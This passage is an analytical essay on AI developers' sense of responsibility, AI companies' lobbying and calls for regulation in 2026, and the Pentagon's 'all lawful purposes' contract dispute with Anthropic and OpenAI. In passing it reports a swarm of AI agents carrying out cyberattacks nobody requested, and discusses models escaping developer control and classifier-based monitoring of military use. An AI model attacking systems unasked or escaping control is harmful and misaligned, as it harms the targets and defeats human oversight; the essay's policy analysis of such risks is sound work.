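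Other interviews support the claim that developers care but have little help. In *Understanding AI and power*, practitioners described dealing with ethical questions informally and as they came up. A technologist in Europe said that work on fair representation often depended on an individual willing to argue for it, especially if it had no commercial value. A researcher in West Africa spoke of having to be "a responsible and irresponsible developer at the same time". A drone developer interviewed for *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* worried constantly that someone would use the drones to kill, and said, "I don't know even how to defend that, because I still do it".

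Widder and Nafus met an engineer whose executives had cancelled two large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the cancellations but learned of them from an announcement, and he wished engineers could take part in such decisions. If he is typical, companies could help a lot by giving their staff time to examine a product's effects, colleagues to consult and a safe way to object. Engineers who don't care would need firmer rules instead. There are probably engineers of both kinds, and those who can never act on their concerns may eventually stop having them.

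### Words and conduct

Interviews are good evidence of how people justify themselves, including which excuses they expect a stranger to accept, but much weaker evidence of what they do. An engineer who says ethics is the client's job may still add a safeguard nobody asked for, and one who stresses fairness may release a biased model.

*This is Just a Prototype*, a study of start-up-like software projects, shows how much developers' stated concerns can differ from their conduct. The developers felt most responsible for fixing bugs and meeting project goals, such as "keeping the project on schedule". They also raised wider ethical concerns as the interviews went on, but these did not affect how they worked. To learn more about conduct, researchers would have to sit in on meetings and read records of design decisions. Companies are unlikely to welcome that, since many of Orr and Davis's participants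 were reluctant to discuss even the details of their own systems.

Samples of 11, 21 or 27 volunteers also cannot show what share of the profession holds a view. People who agree to talk about ethics may well care about it more than their colleagues do. Among the researchers, Nafus worked at Intel and Zarrin directs a Microsoft research centre, and participants may speak more carefully to someone from a large technology company. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and Widder and Nafus do not flatter the industry.

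Orr and Davis also finished their interviews before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as did Widder and Nafus. Since then, many companies have begun building products on general-purpose models that they rent from other companies. This has probably made modularity a bigger obstacle, because a toymaker that rents a model through an interface can learn very little about how the developer trained it.

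### Agents and AI-written code

The best recent evidence comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 35 IBM developers of AI agents. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product, then diagrammed the causes and consequences of one risk and their team's response to it. The developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's performance, its adoption or the company's legal compliance, and paid less attention to wider harms such as lost jobs.

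Fifteen of the 35 described limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside what they saw as their job. "I'm the tech guy," one said, adding that regulatory matters were "not really my concern". Lee and colleagues note that Orr and Davis found something similar. The figure counts only those who raised the subject, so the other 20 did not necessarily accept more responsibility. All 35 had already worked on reducing risks, so developers in general may feel less responsible than this group. The three people who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time, though they discussed the themes with co-authors who did not.

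AI agents seem to have sharpened the old disagreement. One developer called his product "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if it worked badly. Another said that when an agent makes a mistake, "you don't want to fire an employee because of it". Eight of the 35 worried that it was unclear who would answer for an agent's actions, for example when several teams had each built part of the system.

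Some developers responded by letting the agent decide less. Seven limited its autonomy, for instance by making it ask a person before deleting anything, and one replaced a flexible agent with a fixed sequence of steps. These measures make it easier to tell who decided what, but they also make the product less useful. Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risks and performance.

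The practitioners in Orr and Davis's study accepted some responsibility because nobody else understood the technical decisions they made. AI-written code affects that responsibility, because a coding agent can now make many of those decisions. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds a feature to a program. The agent also decides how long the program keeps users' data, whether personal details go into its logs and whether blind people can use the new screen with a screen reader. The developer who approves the change may not notice these decisions. The company that trained the agent shaped its defaults without knowing anything about this particular program.

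Cheong and colleagues reviewed 33 philosophy papers and did not interview developers, so they cannot say how often this happens. They leave open whether someone who approves a large set of AI-written changes really controls them. They advise teams to list the choices an agent must refer to a person, keep each change small enough to read, and record who approved it. No software team has tested this advice. They also point out that phrases such as "the agent decided" name no one accountable.

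## Whether companies that ask for rules support them and get them

Many of the engineers in those interviews left ethical questions to lawmakers. That works only if lawmakers make rules, and AI companies have considerable influence over whether they do and what the rules contain. If a company says governments should decide but its lobbyists block the rules, the company still makes the decision itself. In the autumn of 2026 the largest developers asked for limits on their own work, so their requests can be compared with their earlier lobbying and with what became law.

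### An essay and an accord

In June 2026, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic had until then asked governments mainly for transparency laws and export controls. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that developers must make their models more capable at a slower rate. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps.

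1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

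Anthropic committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other companies. Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, backed the general direction, according to VandeHei and Allen's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he did not think the industry should police itself.

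The US government first chose to let AI companies regulate themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". The signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

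So governments can also defer to developers. Amodei had asked governments to require something of every leading developer, and the president returned the question to the developers. Amodei signed, but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government apparently could not block a model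 that seemed likely to cause $5 billion in losses through ordinary errors in banking software.

The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

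Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) found in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft was much weaker. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". But Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and the automation of AI research.

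Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thought the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

The instructions to the court contained a value choice much like the cut-off for job applicants. The judge had to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. A judge following those instructions would tend to leave models in use that should be blocked.

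*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino. Cimino said that the thresholds came from California law, that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, and that Anthropic would revise the wording on pre-emption. Mowshowitz answered that some AI disasters may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, since the government had blacklisted it earlier that year in the Pentagon dispute. But it could have guarded against arbitrary officials by asking for a quick appeal after a block instead of a trial before one.

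Anthropic has described the draft's status in two ways. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying in October that it represented the company's published framework and that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". In December, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic must now be judged by its actions, Amodei replied that the text was not even a first draft, that some congressional offices had asked for it, and that he had never read it because it was not a major effort to pass a bill. He took responsibility for the mistakes of presenting the text as though it were a complete bill and drafting the pre-emption clause too broadly. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports the post and the anger it caused, including from one critic who asked why the head of a private AI company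 should be designing American law.

Legislators often ask companies for draft text, partly because the companies understand the technology, and Congress could have rejected this draft. But the draft took a side on contested questions, as Microsoft's 2018 proposal on facial recognition had. Whoever writes the first draft also chooses the thresholds that others then debate.

### The statements of 30 November

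On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, three developers called for limits within hours of each other.

Anthropic's request was the most detailed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to VandeHei and Allen, he suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. He also suggested that government should have authority to block training as well as releases, which goes well beyond the October draft.

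OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, proposed two principles (quoted in Downes, 2026): there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes thought this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a duty to demonstrate safety before going further could be very strict. But the principles don't specify who would judge the demonstration, and OpenAI also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

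Google DeepMind asked for the least. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

### What had become law

None of this was federal law by early December. The FRONTIER Act had not passed, and the White House accord was still voluntary. VandeHei and Allen summed up the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

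Several governments had made narrower rules before the autumn. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. None of these three laws sets the kind of speed limit Amodei wants. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Amodei called the strongest such law in the country.

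The companies are not the main reason Congress had passed nothing since September. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Republicans controlled both chambers and followed Trump, who had dismissed calls for regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats take over both the House and the Senate in January 2027, though Trump could still veto a bill. Eleven weeks is also very little time for a legislature to pass one. The companies' earlier record is better evidence of whether they support rules, because they had bills to support or oppose then.

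### The lobbying record

SB 1047, the California safety bill of 2024, was the first major test. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked legislators to remove a proposed state agency and narrow the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe, among other changes. After they made many of these changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his December post, Amodei said he had personally drafted several alternative structures for the bill, written most of Anthropic's letter on amendments and telephoned the governor.

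The table lists the companies' positions since then. The EU code of practice is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 in California | Federal pre-emption | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it before it passed | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025; included pre-emption in its 2026 draft | Signed |
| OpenAI | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | Asked for it in 2025 | Signed |
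| Google | Did not endorse it | Asked for it in 2025 | Signed, with reservations |
| Meta | Did not endorse it | Lobbied for the ten-year ban, according to the Financial Times | Refused to sign |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban from a budget bill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained in June 2025 that the RAISE Act was too broad, but Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the version that Hochul signed.

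OpenAI's record in Europe is the clearest case of a company asking for regulation while resisting specific rules. In June 2023, weeks after Altman told the US Senate that government intervention would be critical, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. This position, a version of "regulate uses, not models", would have moved many of the law's duties from OpenAI to its customers.

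Donors have funded both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman, who gave his own money. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman thus helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of an AI safety law about a year before he signed a request for limits on superintelligence. He could reply that he wants federal limits and objects only to differing state ones.

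Meta set up its own super PACs, including one for California with $20 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Amodei says Anthropic also pushed for bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts that were stronger than SB 53.

### Studies of what companies say and how they influence policy

Two studies suggest why general statements reveal so little. In *Talking Past Each Other?* (2024), Evers compared how Google, Microsoft and the European Commission wrote about ethical AI. She used critical discourse analysis, a close reading for the assumptions and interests behind a text. Her sources, dated 2017 to June 2023, included ethical principles, company blogs, the Commission's policy papers, and the companies' responses to public consultations. She asked whether all three used the same words and meant the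 same things by them, using transparency and fairness as examples.

From 2018 to 2021, while the rules under discussion were voluntary, the companies and the Commission largely agreed. Once the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the prospect of binding law pushed them to reveal what they wanted and exposed political conflicts. Evers thinks the Commission also used ethics as a means to economic growth, so she does not treat it as neutral.

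She acknowledges that two companies are a small sample, that she chose which passages to analyse, and that she cannot show that the AI Act alone caused the change. Still, her finding fits the events of 2026 well. Few safety advocates objected to Anthropic's general principles, but many objected within days of seeing a version in legislative language.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. Fifteen described companies shaping which problems policymakers consider, 13 described direct advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some policy goals over others. These are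 informed opinions, not measurements of influence, but they describe a wider range of outcomes than the usual account of capture, in which a large company uses strict rules to drive out small rivals.

### Sincerity, delay and capture

The simplest explanation for the executives' calls for rules in 2026 is that they are sincere. A company can want a rule that it does not follow alone, just as a fishing crew can want a quota and keep fishing until there is one. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, postponed releases and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, which gives those employees a reason to want limits.

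A more suspicious explanation is that companies call for regulation to gain time. The calls make a company look responsible while it keeps building, and it can ask for a federal law or a global pact as a way to oppose a state bill that might actually pass. The White House accord fits this explanation because the companies made a public commitment but took on no legal duties. OpenAI answers that one national standard is better than fifty state ones, which is reasonable in principle because the same model serves every state. But when a company uses this argument against a state law and Congress then does nothing, no law applies.

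David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large developers can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but companies making small custom models cannot. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but half the revenue of a company earning $10 million. A speed limit could also help the leading company stay ahead, because its competitors would have to wait too.

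Amodei has acknowledged that supporting regulation gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture. His best defence is that his proposals concern frontier developers, and a law can exempt small companies. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Sacks's objection would be strong against a law without such an exemption. Safety advocates reply that some small models are dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter, and Sacks's point about costs becomes stronger again as legislators accept this. A speed limit would also slow Anthropic's use of its best models in its own research, which may be its greatest advantage over its rivals.

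The main complaint about Anthropic's October draft was that it would bind large developers too lightly while removing stronger state laws, not that it would burden small companies. This is a different worry about capture, closer to the one that Wei and colleagues' experts described.

### Conduct that would tell them apart

These explanations predict different behaviour in some situations and the same behaviour in others.

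| What the company does | If sincere | If delaying | If seeking capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backs a specific bill that could pass | Yes | No | If the bill favours it |
| Adopts the rule before it has to | Often | Only if it is cheap | If rivals would find it harder |
| Supports exempting small, low-risk firms | Yes | Either way | No |
| Lets a regulator tighten the rules later | Yes | No | Only if it expects to influence the regulator |
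| Keeps state laws until a federal law is stronger | Yes | No | Only if they favour it |

Voluntary restraint is therefore weaker evidence of a company's sincerity than it looks. Anthropic's embedded evaluators suggest that it isn't merely stalling, but a company that has already paid for evaluators also gains if its competitors have to pay for them. Support for exemptions and for a regulator with discretion to act is better evidence that a company is sincere rather than seeking regulatory capture.

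By these tests, Anthropic's record doesn't look like delay. It endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed, opposed the ten-year ban and spent money supporting regulation. The October draft is the main evidence to the contrary, because it combined pre-emption with a regulator that could never raise its standards. Amodei's November principles are much stricter, but they are not yet a bill. OpenAI's record up to 2025 looks more like delay, because it repeatedly preferred some other rule to the one under consideration, but it also signed the EU code and supported the final RAISE Act. Google has mostly asked for federal rules and joined voluntary ones. Meta has openly opposed so many rules that it makes little sense to ask whether its support for regulation is sincere.

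If the new Congress takes up the FRONTIER Act or something stronger, that will be a better test of whether companies sincerely want rules. A sincere company would support the bill even if it let officials halt the company's own models, and would keep supporting it when it looked likely to pass. Amodei has said he would read every word of a serious bill twice and spend weeks in Washington talking to legislators about it.

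## What "all lawful purposes" settled in the Pentagon contracts of 2026

A company that promises to follow the law still has to decide what to do where the law is vague or does not cover the case. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted its AI suppliers to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused and OpenAI agreed. Because the dispute went to court, many of the emails and memos behind it are now public. Readers can use them to check whether a company that defers to the law stops making value choices.

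### The contract, the demand and the deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed customers to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while these restrictions were in place.

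In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract to buy AI services.

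Amodei gave the Pentagon two kinds of reason for refusing. The first was that Claude was not reliable enough for these uses, and that Anthropic knew Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer can reasonably claim to know this about its own model. The second was that surveillance law had not anticipated AI, and that giving up the limits would contradict the company's values. This is a moral judgement, and the Pentagon could fairly ask what mandate Anthropic had to make it for the military.

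Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

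Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. OpenAI signed its own agreement that evening, which set off the wave of ChatGPT uninstalls.

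On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notice that it was a risk to national security. The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with the company, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces part of the company's contract and sets out three "red lines". The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to some limits. The table compares each red line with the contract wording of 27 February and with the other measures OpenAI relies on.

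| OpenAI's red line | Limit in the contract | Limit in the technology or staffing |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with the laws cited | OpenAI's classifiers and its security-cleared staff |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The models run only in the cloud, plus classifiers and staff |
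| No high-stakes automated decisions | None where the same authorities require a person's approval | Classifiers and staff |

The contractual limits are conditional, unlike the red lines, which are flat prohibitions. If no law, regulation or policy requires human control of a particular weapon, this wording does not stop the model from directing it. The contract also cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires rigorous testing before autonomous weapons are deployed but does not ban them.

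The surveillance clause has similar gaps. It requires the Pentagon to handle private information under the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) and Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies. It also cites Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. But its ban on "unconstrained" monitoring seems to permit monitoring with some constraints, and the clause does not specify how many. Another sentence rules out domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws allow it.

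OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen its limits. But *A Tale of Three Contracts* reports that almost all the legal opinions Mowshowitz saw rejected this interpretation. The published text gives a date only for Directive 3000.09. That gives OpenAI some basis for arguing that the 2023 version will continue to apply, though Mowshowitz thinks the directive is little practical barrier. The other laws have no such date, and unless an unpublished clause changes this, an ordinary promise to comply with FISA would mean complying with whatever FISA requires at the time.

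OpenAI had negotiated for only three days, and it amended the agreement on 2 March. Under the new wording, the Pentagon must not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

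### Bought data about Americans

The reference to commercially acquired information concerns a practice that may be legal but many people think is wrong. Phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records, including to government agencies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. Agencies have argued that this requirement doesn't apply when they buy similar records on the open market. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop most such purchases without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

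A supplier that allows "all lawful purposes" may therefore be allowing this too, although Congress has never approved it. Amodei complained about this gap in the law.

Mowshowitz, who relies partly on private sources, reports that this kind of data was the last obstacle in Anthropic's negotiations. Anthropic offered to let the Pentagon use Claude for work under FISA, provided the work did not include analysing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to analyse that data but was willing to compromise on other wording. It had wanted to promise human oversight and the ability to switch a system off only "as appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers regarded as a loophole, and it offered to drop most uses of that phrase. Mowshowitz plainly sympathises with Anthropic, so his account of private talks needs some caution. If he is right, both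 sides were willing to obey the law and disagreed about one practice that the law seems to allow.

OpenAI's amendment appears to prohibit that practice. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, welcomed the wording as an improvement on current law if everyone applies it in good faith. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he also imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would get around it.

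1. The contract cites FISA, so "surveillance" should have its technical meaning there, which concerns intercepting communications. Analysing records that the government has bought does not count.
2. "Tracking" means following a particular person over time. A single search for everyone who visited a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York is not tracking.
3. "Monitoring" also continues over time, so a one-off search is not monitoring either.

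Carson wasn't predicting that the Pentagon would argue this, and he thought most intelligence officials act in good faith. He also helps lead Public First, whose political arm Anthropic has funded. But his argument shows how much the amendment's effect depends on who defines its words. If the amendment bans the analysis of bought records, the Pentagon gave OpenAI an exception to lawful use much like the one it had refused Anthropic. If Carson's imaginary lawyer is right, the Pentagon can keep analyzing those records with OpenAI's models, and the amendment adds little to existing law.

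### Limits in the software

OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which is the training, filters and monitoring that control what a model will do. It runs the models on cloud servers instead of handing them over, and it can update the classifiers that detect forbidden uses. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, and OpenAI's safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI argues that this arrangement protects its red lines better than usage policies, which it says other labs mainly relied on.

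That is a good argument, at least against Anthropic's arrangement. The district court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not enforce them technologically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Mowshowitz had written in March that the military version of Claude had classifiers that could refuse requests, and engineers who could monitor them. The court described only a tool that logged risk scores. The tool could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see its results. The court's account is probably more reliable, because it rests on sworn declarations that the government did not rebut.

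But a classifier has to draw the line that the contract leaves vague. If an analyst runs the search about the mosque, OpenAI's software must either allow it or block it. Someone at OpenAI will have chosen the examples used to train the classifier to recognize surveillance, and someone will have decided how suspicious a request must be before the software intervenes.

Suppose analysts send 100,000 requests a month, 100 of which amount to surveillance of Americans. A strict classifier catches 95 of these but also blocks one in 200 of the legitimate requests, or about 500. A looser one wrongly blocks only about 50 but catches just 60 of the 100. With the strict classifier, OpenAI would block about 13 more legitimate requests for each additional case of surveillance it stopped. Some of those legitimate requests might concern an urgent threat. The phrase "all lawful purposes" doesn't help an engineer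 decide whether this is a good trade.

Altman had told his employees that OpenAI does not make operational decisions for the Pentagon. This is true in the sense that nobody at the company chooses targets, but a filter that blocks a request during an operation affects that operation. The decision about what to block is also harder for the public to examine than a contract term. Journalists and lawyers argued for weeks over a few published sentences of OpenAI's agreement, but they cannot inspect filters on a classified network.

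It is also unclear how much OpenAI's software may refuse. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic and the Pentagon cared so much about the wording in their talks because both believed that a supplier that promised all lawful use could not deliberately build a model to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. OpenAI evidently believes that a supplier can. If OpenAI is wrong, the Pentagon could treat some refusals as a breach of contract, and OpenAI would have less discretion than it says.

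To keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI relies mainly on limiting where they run. It says that such a weapon needs a model on an "edge" device (the weapon itself or other hardware in the field), and its contract covers only the cloud. This rules out a drone that carries the model on board and keeps fighting after it loses its connection. It is less clear whether this also rules out a model on a server that sends instructions to a connected drone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because the model would always run in the cloud anyway.

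### The Pentagon's case against a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over the military's operational decisions. The best evidence for this is a sworn declaration by Michael, who said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company "in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing a swarm of enemy drones could not sensibly wait for a company to respond. This is a practical version of Luckey's objection that suppliers should not interpret vague limits during a war.

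The Pentagon also worried about hidden biases in AI models. Michael wrote that a model is a "black box", and that a supplier hostile to the military's plans could build such biases into it. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive took no further action, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Still, a commander might reasonably wonder what the company would do if it did object to an operation.

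The Pentagon's position can be defended without suspecting sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". Soldiers need to know before an operation that their equipment will work as directed.

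Anthropic answers that it was open about its limits from the start. It had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A buyer who knows about a limit before signing can plan around it or buy elsewhere. That is a good answer when the buyer has a replacement, but the Pentagon had none in February 2026, because OpenAI's and xAI's models were not yet ready for classified networks. The Pentagon therefore had good reason to look for other suppliers, but much less reason to bar a uniform maker from using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth's order seemed to do.

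The Pentagon's choice of OpenAI to replace Anthropic is also odd if its main fear was a supplier's technical control. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, whereas OpenAI runs the servers and can change the filters while the military is using the system. Perhaps the Pentagon cared more about whether a supplier would defer to it, and was satisfied because OpenAI accepted that the department decides which uses are lawful.

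### The California ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to sue twice. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington, one designation relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers military procurement, and the other on section 4713 of title 41, which comes from a 2018 law on supply chain security.

In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended the first, together with Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled on it on 27 August, finding for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

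Lin's reading of Section 3252 matters most for the question of deferring to law. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that this means covert acts, but Anthropic had insisted on contract terms openly. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

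She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. In his memo, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused it of arrogance in his announcement. The same usage restrictions had applied for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. The government had also denied Anthropic due process by blacklisting it without notice. Much of the memo depended on the fear that Anthropic could disable a deployed model, and if the company had been able to respond, it could have explained that it had no way to do so. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

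The procedure was poor too. Under the Pentagon's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael did it instead, while negotiating the contract. He finished one working day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. The statute requires officials to consider milder measures first, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Her ruling protects a company that asks for limits on the military from punishment beyond losing the work, but she did not hold that a supplier has any right to set those limits.

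### The appeals court ruling

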